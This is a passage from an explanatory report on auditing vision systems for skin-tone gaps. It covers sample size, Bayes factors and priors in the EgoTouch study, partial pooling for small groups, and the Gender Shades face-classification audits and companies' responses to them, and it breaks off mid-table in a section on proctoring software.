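The second row describes a real gap that is too small to matter, which is what Huang and colleagues believed they had found. The third row is the likely result of a study of their size. With five people in one group and seven in the other, the 90% interval reaches 0.98° either side of the measured gap, so DeltaDorsal could pass with a 1° margin only if the measured gap were almost exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of passing when there is no true gap, a team would need about 15 people per group for a 1° margin and about 58 for a 0.5° margin.

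The team has to choose the margin before seeing the results, as it does with the boundaries between skin-tone groups. It can record the margin, the groups and the unit of analysis in a dated plan.

### Who is missing from the sample

Better statistics can't show how well a system works on people who weren't recorded. In *WristP²*, Xi, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a wristband camera that estimates hand pose and pressure, and trained it on 133,000 frames from 20 people. Their lighting plan was better than PressureVision's because each person sat for several sessions, each at a random light level from nearly dark to 2,000 lux. But all 20 participants had Fitzpatrick types II to IV. Xi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave other skin tones to future work. Even if errors stayed flat from type II to type IV, they could rise on type VI, where a crease may be too faint to distinguish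 from the camera's noise.

Headset makers have far more users than any of these studies had participants, but they publish less. Meta's *Hands Technology*, a developer guide updated in March 2026, says the company trained its hand model on a dataset that included different skin tones, hand shapes and lighting. Mohsen (2025), in *Introducing Integrated Hand Tracking for Varjo XR-4 Series*, makes a similar claim for the Finnish headset maker Varjo and promises "robust and inclusive performance". Ultraleap's *What Makes Great Hand Tracking* (2023) describes the company's infrared tracker as trained on diverse hands, and advises headset manufacturers to try any tracker on a wide range of users. None of the three reports errors by skin tone. Varied training data makes a gap less likely, but developers still have to measure the errors to find out whether one remains.

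Pico, ByteDance's headset brand, came closest to admitting a gap. According to UploadVR's *Pico 4 Update Further Improves Controller-Free Hand Tracking*, the company said a software update had made tracking more reliable for darker skin tones. That implies there was room for improvement, but without error rates from before and after the update, outsiders can't tell how large the gap was or whether it closed.

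Independent tests don't close this gap yet. Godden, Steedman and Pan (2025), in *Robotic Characterization of Markerless Hand-Tracking on Meta Quest Pro and Quest 3*, mounted a model hand on a robot arm and moved it in front of the headsets. This makes the movements highly repeatable but leaves out differences between people. The same rig could help test the effect of skin tone if a tester cast one hand shape in several measured colours and ran identical movements with each. Any change in error would then come from the surface colour. Coloured silicone doesn't crease or scatter light quite like skin, so the tester would still need to confirm the result with people.

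## Bayesian tests of whether a factor matters

Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayesian test can in principle provide evidence that a gap is zero. Mollyn and Harrison's Bayesian test of EgoTouch found moderate evidence that neither skin tone nor arm hair affected accuracy. This is a stronger claim than PressureVision's "no significant difference", but it is based on half as many people.

### Comparing two predictions

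A Bayes factor measures which of two models predicted the data better, and by how much. Suppose a face log-in fails for 5% of light-skinned people, and a tester tries it on 20 people with dark skin. It fails for one of them. The first model, H0, has the same 5% failure rate for dark skin. The second, H1, has a rate of 15%. The probability of one particular person failing and the other 19 succeeding is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 0.0189, under H0 and 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹, or 0.0068, under H1. The Bayes factor is the second number divided by the first:

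BF10 = p(data | H1) / p(data | H0) = 0.36

The subscript gives the order of the division, so BF01 is the reciprocal of BF10, here about 2.8 in favour of H0. If three people had failed instead of one, BF10 would be about 4.1 in favour of the 15% model.

The answer depends heavily on what H1 predicts:

| Failure rate on dark skin under H1 | BF10 after 1 failure in 20 |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0.98 |
| 15% | 0.36 |
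| 50% | 0.00005 |

The last row is evidence only against an enormous gap, however strong it looks. Data from the same 20 people can't distinguish a 6% failure rate from a 5% one.

In practice nobody knows which rate to put into H1, so the tester gives a weight to each of many possible gaps. These weights form the prior, and H1's prediction is the weighted average of the predictions for each gap. If the prior puts much of its weight on huge gaps, H1 predicts small ones badly, and the test favors H0 more easily.

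### Labels and odds

van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2020), in *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, give the usual labels. A Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, which other writers call anecdotal, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. Evidence for no effect uses the same steps turned over, so a BF10 between 1/3 and 1/10 is moderate evidence for H0. The guidelines treat these as rules of thumb, and warn that a Bayes factor of 3 is no reason to accept a hypothesis outright.

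They also list five common misreadings, starting with the belief that a Bayes factor gives the odds that an effect exists. To get those odds, the reader has to multiply it by the odds they would have given before seeing the data:

odds after = odds before × BF10

EgoTouch reported a BF10 of 0.169 for skin tone, which multiplies a reader's prior odds of a skin-tone effect by 0.169. A reader who started at even odds would end at a probability of 0.169 / 1.169, or 14%. One who started at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) after reading about other failing cameras would end at 40%, and a sceptic who started at 20% would end at 4%. For hair, the BF10 was 0.138, so a reader who started at even odds would end at 12%.

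### The default prior for group differences

To test whether two groups differ, the tester needs a prior for the size of the difference. The usual prior is a Cauchy distribution over the difference measured in standard deviations, so it works for milliseconds, degrees or percentage points. This curve is symmetrical and centred on zero, like a bell curve but with much fatter tails.

The width of the curve is its scale, r. *Using the 'BayesFactor' package, version 0.9.2+* (Morey, 2026), the manual for a widely used free program, lists the current default for two groups as 0.707. With this default, the prior gives a 50% probability that the difference lies between −0.707 and 0.707 standard deviations (R-bloggers, *Bayes factor t tests, part 2*). The program also offers a "wide" setting of 1 and an "ultrawide" one of 1.414.

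EgoTouch's accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. At that standard deviation, the default prior gives a 50% chance that the gap between two groups is larger than 2.5 points and a 22% chance that it is larger than 7 points. The system's average error was only 5.1%, so the prior seems to put far too much probability on large gaps for a system that works well on most people.

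*Default Bayes factors for ANOVA designs* (Rouder, Morey and colleagues, 2012) extended these priors to tests with several groups, because researchers who preferred Bayes factors to p-values had few ready-made formulas. R Documentation's *Function to compute Bayes factors for ANOVA designs* lists the default scale for several groups as 1/2. This looks narrower than 0.707, but the model is written differently, and with two groups the two settings give the same answer.

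### The EgoTouch study

To find out when a finger actually touched the skin, Mollyn and Harrison taped a small pressure sensor covered in copper foil to the underside of each participant's fingertip, where the camera couldn't see it. The foil registered contact and the sensor measured force.

Each of the 15 participants wore a head-mounted camera. At four places on the arm and hand, they tapped, pressed lightly, pressed hard and hovered as close to the skin as they could. They did this once indoors and once outdoors, sitting, standing or walking as they liked. Light levels ranged from 12 lux under distant street lamps to 35,000 lux in full sun. Four extra rounds for the other fingers brought each person's total to 36 rounds of about 30 seconds. Mollyn and Harrison then ran leave-one-person-out tests.

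During training, they also varied the brightness of each image by a random factor of 0.2 to 2.2. This showed the network darker and lighter pictures of skin, which could reduce a skin-tone gap, but a digitally dimmed picture of a pale arm doesn't have the sensor noise of a real dim recording.

Participants judged their own Fitzpatrick type from a printed scale:

| Fitzpatrick type | II | III | IV | V | VI |
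|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The counts for the four hair grades, from nil to dense, were 4, 6, 2 and 3. Average accuracy per frame was 94.9%, with the standard deviation of 3.5 points used above.

Mollyn and Harrison tested five factors. They call the method a "Bayesian factor analysis", but it is a set of Bayes factor tests and has nothing to do with factor analysis, an older technique for finding hidden variables. The right-hand column below converts their results to probabilities at even prior odds:

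| Factor | BF10 | Probability of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.169 | 14% |
| Hair density | 0.138 | 12% |
| Touch location | 1.023 | 51% |
| Lighting | 1.025 | 51% |
| Touch type | 4.277 | 81% |

The published table also has a column headed "Error (%)", with 0.430 for skin tone and 0.476 for hair. These figures almost certainly measure how precisely the computer calculated the Bayes factor, as in the JASP guidelines, though they could easily be mistaken for error rates or gaps. An error of 0.43% on a Bayes factor of 0.169 is less than 0.001, so the calculation was stable, but that doesn't make a sample of 15 people more informative.

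### Where the wording and the table disagree

Mollyn and Harrison write that touch location did not affect accuracy and cite a BF10 below 1, but their table gives 1.023. Although the discrepancy is trivial, a Bayes factor near 1 favours neither an effect nor its absence, so it can't support a claim of no effect. In follow-up comparisons, they found a BF10 of 3.225 for better accuracy on the outer forearm than on the back of the hand. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it just passes the usual cutoff of 3 for moderate evidence.

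Accuracy was relatively high on the outer forearm, usually the hairiest of the four places, which is mildly reassuring about hair. But the places also differ in shape and in how much the two hands overlap in the picture, and overlapping hands confused the MediaPipe hand tracker.

The lighting result has the same problem. The text reports anecdotal evidence that lighting made no difference, but the table gives a Bayes factor of 1.025, which supports a difference and no difference almost equally. Accuracy was 94.7% indoors and 95.7% outdoors. With 15 people measured in both places and the default prior, that Bayes factor corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from 0.2 points worse outdoors to 2.2 points better. The test also compared places rather than light levels, and only two participants were recorded at night.

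Noise also affects these tests. Mollyn and Harrison found strong evidence that hard presses, at 97.7%, were more accurate than light presses, at 95.2% (BF10 = 25.91). Taps were less accurate still, at 94.5%, but the Bayes factor for hard presses against taps was 0.48. Accuracy varied more for taps, with a standard deviation of 15.4 points against 11.6 for light presses, so the larger gap produced weaker evidence of a difference. Mollyn and Harrison describe taps as performing equally to both kinds of press, but the Bayes factors of 0.48 against hard presses and 0.85 against light presses are only weak evidence of equality by their own labels.

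Some of that noise came from the recording equipment. The camera and the touch sensor ran on separate clocks, which drifted apart by up to 133 milliseconds. When Mollyn and Harrison allowed for the drift, accuracy rose from 94.9% to 97.3%, so nearly half of the apparent errors came from timing, which has no obvious link to skin. Repeating the skin-tone test on the corrected scores might reveal a gap that the timing errors hid, or give better grounds for ruling one out.

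### What 15 people could show

Suppose a tester compares the four people with types IV to VI with the other 11. The standard error of the gap is

3.5 × √(1/4 + 1/11) ≈ 2.0 points,

and with so few people the 95% interval reaches 2.16 standard errors either way, or ±4.4 points. That is close to the whole average error rate of 5.1%. If the two groups had exactly the same average, the data would still be consistent with touch errors being nearly twice as common on darker skin.

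The most favourable Bayes factor for "no effect" also comes when the two averages are identical. For two groups, the default test then reduces to a short formula:

BF10 = 2 × e^(a/2) × [1 − Φ(√a)], where a = r² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. With 4 and 11 people and r = 0.707, a is 1.47 and the formula gives

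2 × 2.08 × 0.113 ≈ 0.47.

That is weak evidence. At even prior odds it leaves a 32% probability of an effect, the lowest any result from these two groups could give under the default prior. If the four had scored 3 points below the others, the Bayes factor would have been about 0.9. A Bayes factor of 3 would have required a measured gap of more than 5 points.

Keeping all five Fitzpatrick types separate reduces the lowest possible Bayes factor, because the alternative model then makes more predictions that can fail. With one average score per person, the default test for several groups gives a Bayes factor of about 0.28 if all five types have identical averages. The minimum for the four hair grades is about 0.27. The published values, 0.169 and 0.138, are well below both minimums.

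So the published tests probably counted several rows per person. This is an inference, since Mollyn and Harrison name neither the prior nor the software, and a much wider prior could also explain the published results. But they write that the test used "all our data" across locations, touch types and lighting, which would give up to 32 rows per participant and 480 in total.

The error percentages in the EgoTouch table, 0.43% and 0.476%, also suggest a model with other factors, perhaps including the participant. Morey explains that the BayesFactor program estimates its answer by random sampling only when a model has more than one categorical factor or mixes categories with continuous measures. His single-factor examples have errors of 0.01% or less, while those with several factors mostly have errors above 0.5%.

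Extra rows per participant lower the floor on the Bayes factor, so the evidence for "no effect" can look stronger with no new participants. If the test treated 480 rows as 480 people, identical averages in the two groups would give about 0.11 instead of 0.47. A model with a random effect for each participant is better, but the floor can still drop because the program's default prior scales effects by the leftover variation between rows, which can be larger than the variation between people. If the leftover standard deviation were 10 points, the default scale would be about 7 points, or twice the standard deviation between people, and the floor would be roughly 0.21.

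Leaving out the participant can also hide a real effect. Morey's manual uses data on 12 people who each solved four kinds of puzzle. The Bayes factor for an effect of the puzzle's shape is 2.81 with a participant term but 0.611 without one, because differences between fast and slow people then obscure the effect. Lighting and touch location in EgoTouch are similar to puzzle shape in that every participant tried all the settings.

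### How the answer moves with the prior

A tester can check how much the prior matters by changing its width. These are the Bayes factors for the 4 and 11 people if their averages were identical:

| Scale r | Half of expected gaps exceed | BF10 | Probability of an effect, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 points | 0.78 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 points | 0.57 | 36% |
| 0.707 (default) | 2.5 points | 0.47 | 32% |
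| 1 (wide) | 3.5 points | 0.38 | 27% |
| 1.414 (ultrawide) | 4.9 points | 0.29 | 22% |

The data are identical in every row, but the label changes from weak to moderate once the prior is wide enough. A team that wants to report that skin tone doesn't matter therefore benefits from a wide prior. Van Doorn and colleagues recommend reporting the prior, justifying it, and showing the Bayes factor across a range of widths.

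Earlier audits can suggest a sensible width for the prior. On Google's hand-tracking card, errors for types I and VI were 1.36 points higher than for the middle types, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the difference was 0.19 standard deviations. A hand-tracking tester should expect gaps of about that size, which favours a scale near 0.2 over 0.707.

The narrower prior makes evidence of no effect much harder to obtain. If two equal-sized groups have identical averages, the Bayes factor under the default prior falls below 1/3 with 17 people per group and below 1/10 with about 250 per group. With a prior scale of 0.2, getting below 1/3 takes about 205 people per group.

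A tester who expects errors only to rise with darker skin can use a one-sided prior, which puts all the weight on that direction. In one of Morey's examples, this raises the Bayes factor from 17.3 to 34.4. But overexposure can make cameras fail on light skin, so a two-sided test is easier to defend unless the tester has recorded a good reason for the one-sided prior in advance.

Using the order of the skin tones also helps. A test on five separate types allows any pattern, including one where type III does badly and its neighbours do well. Morey's manual gives a comparable example in which guinea pigs received three doses of vitamin C. Models that treated dose as a number fitted better than models that treated it as three unrelated categories, which the manual attributes to the extra flexibility of the categories. For skin tone, a tester could enter the measured ITA as a number and add a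 curved term if errors might rise at both ends of the range.

Bayes factors are useful for groups that are hard to recruit because the tester can keep checking the evidence while recruiting. van Doorn and colleagues give the example of stopping once the Bayes factor reaches 10 in favor of either hypothesis, or once the study reaches a maximum size. A team could keep recruiting people with type V and VI skin under such a rule, provided it fixed the prior beforehand and counted people rather than rows of data.

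### Critics of default priors

The blog Replication Index objects that a default Bayes factor can seem to contradict an ordinary estimate of the same effect. It describes a case from Rouder and co-authors in which the 95% interval ran from 0.055 to 0.275 standard deviations, which excludes zero, while the Bayes factor was 1. The blog interprets the effect as probably small and argues against concluding that it is absent.

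The same thing can happen in an audit. Suppose a touch system is 0.7 points less accurate on 200 people with darker skin than on 200 with lighter skin, with the usual standard deviation of 3.5 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.39 points, so an ordinary test barely finds a gap. The default Bayes factor is about 0.8, slightly in favour of no gap, because the prior gives much of its weight to gaps of several points, and 0.7 is closer to zero than to most of the gaps the prior allows for.

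Defenders of Bayes factors reply that the two numbers measure different things. Van Doorn and colleagues explain that the interval describes how large an effect is, assuming it exists, while the Bayes factor measures the evidence for whether it exists at all. They add that a tester with relevant knowledge can replace the default prior with an informed one, as long as the report justifies it. *Bayes factor functions for reporting outcomes of hypothesis tests* extends this reply by reporting the Bayes factor as a function of the effect size that the alternative assumes, so readers can look up the gap they care about.

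The critics have the stronger argument on skin tone. Melanin changes how much light reaches the sensor, so a gap of exactly zero is hard to believe, and the useful question is whether the gap is large enough to matter. Body hair is similar. A Bayes factor that tests against a gap of exactly zero is better suited to a factor like participants' birthdays, which could plausibly have no effect on accuracy.

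A 2018 article by the psychologist Kruschke explains a decision rule based on the size of the difference. The tester chooses a range of differences too small to matter, called the region of practical equivalence, and checks how it overlaps with the most plausible values after seeing the data. The rule resembles the equivalence tests in the previous section. For the EgoTouch groups of 4 and 11 participants, suppose the measured gap were exactly zero and the tester had not favoured any particular gap beforehand. The probability that the true gap was within 1 point of zero would be only about 37%, and the probability that it exceeded 3 points would be one in six. Kruschke notes that setting the region's limits takes judgement, as does choosing a cutoff for p-values or Bayes factors.

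Specialists also disagree, often strongly, about the best way to analyze data with several rows per person. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* (van Doorn, Aust and colleagues, 2023) reviews seven expert commentaries on questions such as whether to average each person's rows first and which priors to use. A team that reports a single Bayes factor from repeated measurements should publish the model formula, the prior and the data, because another competent analyst might analyze the same data differently.

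### Estimating each group's gap

Instead of asking whether skin tone matters, a tester can estimate the accuracy for each group. The obvious estimate is the group's own average, but with one person of type VI this is just that person's score. The opposite extreme is to use the overall average for everybody, which assumes that there is no gap. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

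w = n / (n + σ² / τ²)

where n is the number of people in the group, σ is the standard deviation between people and τ is the standard deviation between the groups' true averages. More people, or a larger τ, give the group's own data more weight.

With σ = 3.5 and τ = 1, true group averages typically differ from the overall average by about a point. If the overall average is 95 and the only person in a group scores 90, w is 1 / (1 + 12.25), or 0.075, and the estimate is 94.6. If 20 people in the group average 90, w rises to 0.62 and the estimate is 91.9. The estimate moves further with 20 people because one low score could easily come from one unusual arm, which is a hard way to explain an average of 90 across 20 people.

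The result depends on τ, as these estimates for a group averaging 90 show:

| People in group | Estimate if τ = 1 | Estimate if τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| 2 | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 91.6 |
| 8 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| 20 | 91.9 | 90.3 |

The first four rows cover the group sizes in EgoTouch. In a full Bayesian analysis, the tester also puts a prior on τ and updates it with the data. But five groups, two of them with only one person each, provide little information about how much groups differ, so the estimate of τ would depend mostly on the prior.

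With τ = 1, the 95% interval for the group with only one person runs from about 92.7 to 96.5, compared with 83 to 97 without pooling. The narrower interval comes from the assumption that groups are similar, which affects the groups with the fewest people most. In camera testing, these are often the groups with the darkest skin. If a system fails on type VI skin, partial pooling will hide most of the failure from an audit until the team has recruited more people. The raw average and the number of people belong next to every pooled estimate.

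Pooling towards a trend is often safer than pooling towards the overall average. If accuracy falls steadily from type II to type V, the best guess for type VI is lower than for type V. A model with a slope for skin tone, plus a random shift for each type, pulls the type VI estimate towards the value that trend predicts. The estimate can still be too high if accuracy drops suddenly at the darkest tones.

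### Published methods for small groups

Audits of other kinds of AI also have too few people, especially when they divide them by several traits at once, which leaves many groups tiny or empty, as in the earlier grid of skin types and hair grades. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that analysts tend to drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category. It proposes fitting one regression across all the groups, so the estimate for people with dark skin and dense hair can also use data from people with only one of those traits. The paper reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and much better accuracy than calculating each group separately.

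*SureMap* (2024) also estimates all the groups' averages together. One version handles several tasks at once, which would suit a company testing hand tracking, touch and gesture recognition on the same groups of people. *MESD* (2026) scores how stable a model's explanations are and uses the weight n / (n + λ) to steady the scores for small groups. This is the formula above with λ in place of σ² / τ², so the worked example corresponds to a λ of 12.25. An analyst who picks a large λ assumes that groups differ little.

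Counting right and wrong answers frame by frame discards the touch score behind each answer. *Model-based metrics* (2021) instead fits a second model, which can be Bayesian, to describe how the scores vary with group and other traits, and calculates error rates from that model. A tester could use this method to see whether touch scores on dark skin are closer to the threshold, even when most are still on the correct side.

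Unlabelled recordings can also help. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Its Bayesian model learns from the labelled examples how far to trust the system's scores in each group, then applies this to the unlabelled ones. The resulting estimates of fairness gaps had smaller errors than those from labelled data alone. For touch sensing, this would mean filming many more people without the fingertip sensor, the awkward part of the EgoTouch set-up. These would have to be new people, since more video of the same 15 arms adds very little.

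*Fairboard* (2026) shows how to handle repeated measurements. It examined 18 models that outline regions in medical images from 569 patients. Its Bayesian model included patient traits such as age and sex, along with a random effect for each patient and another for each model. In the same notation, an EgoTouch version would be

accuracy ~ skin tone + hair density + lighting + touch type + (1 | participant)

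where the last term is the random effect for each person. *Fairboard* also checked whether the computer had drawn enough random samples for a stable answer, and warned readers about one measure that fell short.

When each person contributes only a success or a failure, the calculation is simpler. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses a standard large-sample test for big groups. For small groups, it uses a Bayesian test that simulates the range of success rates that fit the data. A basic Bayesian version starts with a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely. If a face log-in then works for both of two people with very dark skin, there is a 95% probability that its failure rate on such skin is below 63%. After ten successes out of ten, the limit is 24%. The non-Bayesian method in the section on sample size gave 78% and 26%, so the prior made a large difference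 with two people but very little with ten.

A tester can also decline to test a group that is too small. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for medical risk models, sets a minimum group size and flags anything smaller. It also reports how large a gap the available data could have detected, and it warns that passing this check doesn't turn a weak estimate into evidence of equal performance. EgoTouch had one participant with skin type IV and one with type VI, so under any sensible minimum both groups would get a flag instead of a Bayes factor.

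## Audits of face classification and face detection

Mollyn and Harrison built their touch network, so they could inspect every score it produced. An outsider who suspects a gap in a company's product usually sees only the results it returns. Many companies sell face analysis through an application programming interface (API), a web service that takes a photograph and returns a result such as "female". To audit such a service, the outsider collects photographs whose correct labels are known, submits them as any paying developer would, and counts the mistakes for each group of people. This can measure a gap but rarely reveals its cause, because the company keeps the network and its training images private.

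*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit of this kind. It tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that label a face as male or female.

### Photographs from six parliaments

Existing test sets contained too few people with dark skin. In one US government collection of 500 public figures, only 22 were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and governments publish the portraits under permissive licences.

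Three annotators labelled each person's gender and Fitzpatrick type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Labels guessed from photographs have the weaknesses described earlier, so Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker" to make rating errors of one step matter less. In April and May 2017, they sent all the portraits to the three services, which got these shares of each group wrong:

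| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Each person appears once, so the sample has 1,270 independent cases. The 95% confidence interval for IBM's 34.7% error rate is about 29% to 40%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

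Buolamwini and Gebru's published table probably swaps the labels for positive predictive value and true positive rate. They define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of "female" or "male" answers that were wrong. The arithmetic fits better if it is the share of each group that the service mislabelled. For Face++, 34.5% of 271 darker-skinned women and 0.7% of 318 darker-skinned men come to about 96 mistakes, or 16.2% of all darker-skinned people, close to the published 16.5%. Using the true positive rates as labelled gives only 13.2%. The 6.0% error rate for lighter-skinned women on Face++ also looks too low, since the totals for all women and for all lighter-skinned people imply 9% to 10%. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

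### Why crossing skin tone with gender mattered

IBM's service misclassified 20.3% of women and 5.6% of men. It misclassified 22.4% of darker-skinned people and 3.2% of lighter-skinned people. The larger of these gaps is 19.2 points, but the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men is 34.4 points. The 20.3% error rate for women is an average of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 7.1% for lighter-skinned women, so it describes neither group well.

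Skin tone and gender together also raised error rates by more than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with its error rate for lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's was 1.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women and 6.0 points higher for darker-skinned men. Its error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%, compared with the 7.7% expected if the two effects simply added up.

Measuring error by a single trait can mislead. Face++'s error was 11.8 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin, but it did equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so the whole gap came from women. An engineer who saw only the skin-tone gap might have spent half the budget for fixing it on photographs of men.

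Dividing the groups more finely showed even higher error. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a US House committee that the error reached 47% for women of one of the darker Fitzpatrick types, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Skin or photographs?

Country and skin tone overlapped almost completely in the portraits. Everyone from Senegal and Rwanda was in the darker group, and everyone from Iceland was in the lighter one. The European portraits also tended to be sharper and vary less in pose. These differences in the photographs could have produced an apparent skin-tone gap.

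To test whether differences between countries' photographs explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits had consistent lighting and covered the widest range of skin tones. Microsoft's service misclassified the gender of 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and of nobody else. The subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could be as high as about 10%, still far below 23.8%. Differences between countries' photographs therefore can't explain most of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial shape or customs of gender presentation may vary with skin tone and have been rare in the training images, and they don't conclude that dark skin itself caused the gap.

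Official portraits are also easier to classify than everyday pictures because the subjects cooperate and the light is steady. Buolamwini and Gebru chose them deliberately and expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs. Higher error rates are plausible, but the gap between groups could grow or shrink, and they did not test this.

Thong and colleagues later isolated the effect of skin colour by using an image generator to redraw 30,000 celebrity photographs with lighter or darker skin. They ran newer gender classifiers from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai on the redrawn photographs. With darker skin, Amazon's error rate for women rose from 0.3% to 1.2%, while its rate for men fell from 5.2% to 2.3%. With lighter skin, its error rate for men rose to 9.3%. The Microsoft and Clarifai classifiers were also more likely to label lighter faces as female.

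This matches the direction of the *Gender Shades* results for women, but the effect is about one point instead of 20 or 30. It may be smaller because colour alone never explained much of the original gap, because the newer classifiers are better, or because celebrity photographs are too easy to classify. Redrawing sometimes changed the background or the direction of a person's gaze, so Thong and colleagues compared the altered pictures with redrawn versions of the originals.

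### The 2018 re-audit

In December 2017, before publication, Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies with the company names removed. All three released new versions of their systems within seven months. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Service | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
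|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | about 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | about 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | about 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Kairos and Amazon made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates on all five services. But Microsoft's result shows that a company could nearly close the gap within months, and that the portraits were good enough for accurate classification.

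The comparison suggests that publicly naming companies made them improve, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Companies also update their products without public pressure. The best evidence for an effect is that IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

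Some of the improvement may be specific to this test. The companies did not have the portraits, but the paper described them well enough that IBM rebuilt the set. A service tuned to politicians' portraits might do worse on other people, so a further audit would need new photographs.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon responded within a day. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, argued in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the study ignored confidence scores, used an old version of Rekognition and did not test face recognition. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, made similar points.

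A confidence score is the service's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Raji and Buolamwini accepted the label with the highest confidence score, however low that score was. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97% in their re-audit, because it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence.

A confidence cutoff can reduce errors but also hide a gap. In an invented example, a service mislabels 17 of 100 darker-skinned women. With a 99% cutoff, it might answer for only 55 of them and get two wrong, an error rate of 3.6%, and give no usable answer for the other 45. If the same cutoff removed only five of 100 lighter-skinned men, the gap would now be in missing answers rather than wrong ones. This could happen with real services. In 2017, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75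 to 1 for darker-skinned women. As with missed hands, audits should report the share of people without an answer alongside the error rate.

A confidence cutoff helps only if customers use it. Microsoft and Face++ returned no confidence scores in 2017. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Amazon's software to search for suspects said it set no confidence cutoff, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Buolamwini also said that a system can be highly confident and still be wrong.

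Amazon's complaint about the old version is harder to assess. Amazon updated its service in November 2018, three months after the re-audit, then tested 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. A test of that size would usually detect a gap of about 2 points if error rates were near 3%, so a 31-point gap would have been obvious. But Amazon did not publish the photographs or error rates, and it grouped people by ethnicity instead of skin tone. Buolamwini also asked how many customers had moved to the new version.

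Wood was right that labelling someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are. A service can do badly at one and well at the other, so the re-audit doesn't show how often Amazon's software would match a face to the wrong person. AWS searched for the parliament portraits among a million other faces and got no false matches at its recommended threshold. In an open letter reported by DevClass, researchers replied that Raji and Buolamwini had never claimed to measure matching accuracy and wanted companies to check all such products across combined demographic groups. Buolamwini argued that police could use gender labels to narrow a search, but ITIF called the link to policing unsupported.

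### What happened to the services

In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM shut down its face service and left the market. Amazon stopped police use of its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Amazon still sells Rekognition, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* lists face-based identity checks among its uses. The error rates from 2017 and 2018 are for versions that the companies have since replaced or withdrawn.

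Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that audits of face systems can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. After *Gender Shades*, for example, IBM built a more varied training set from photographs on Flickr, without the consent of the users who had posted them. Companies may also fix only the groups and tasks that an audit covers.

### Faces the software never finds

A service has to detect a face before it can label it. Raji and Buolamwini left undetected faces out of their error rates, so any gap in detection would not appear in their table. Buolamwini has described this as a major problem for studies of face analysis. Her own work began when face software detected her only after she put on a white mask.

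During the Covid pandemic, many universities tested students at home with proctoring software, which monitors them through their webcams and flags possible cheating. One common flag appears when the software can't find a face. In 2020, the law student Areeb Khan couldn't sign in to a practice bar exam because the software reported poor lighting, even in the brightest room of his apartment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*.

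*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) used real exams instead of a prepared set of photographs. The data came from reports that Respondus Monitor, a widely used program, gave instructors at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The sample was 357 students in four large science courses, with one exam each.

A researcher compared a high-resolution webcam picture of each student with an expanded Fitzpatrick chart. A second researcher rated 40 of the pictures and chose the same category 47% of the time, but was within one category 97.5% of the time. The team therefore merged the six categories into three groups:

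| Average per student | Darker (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
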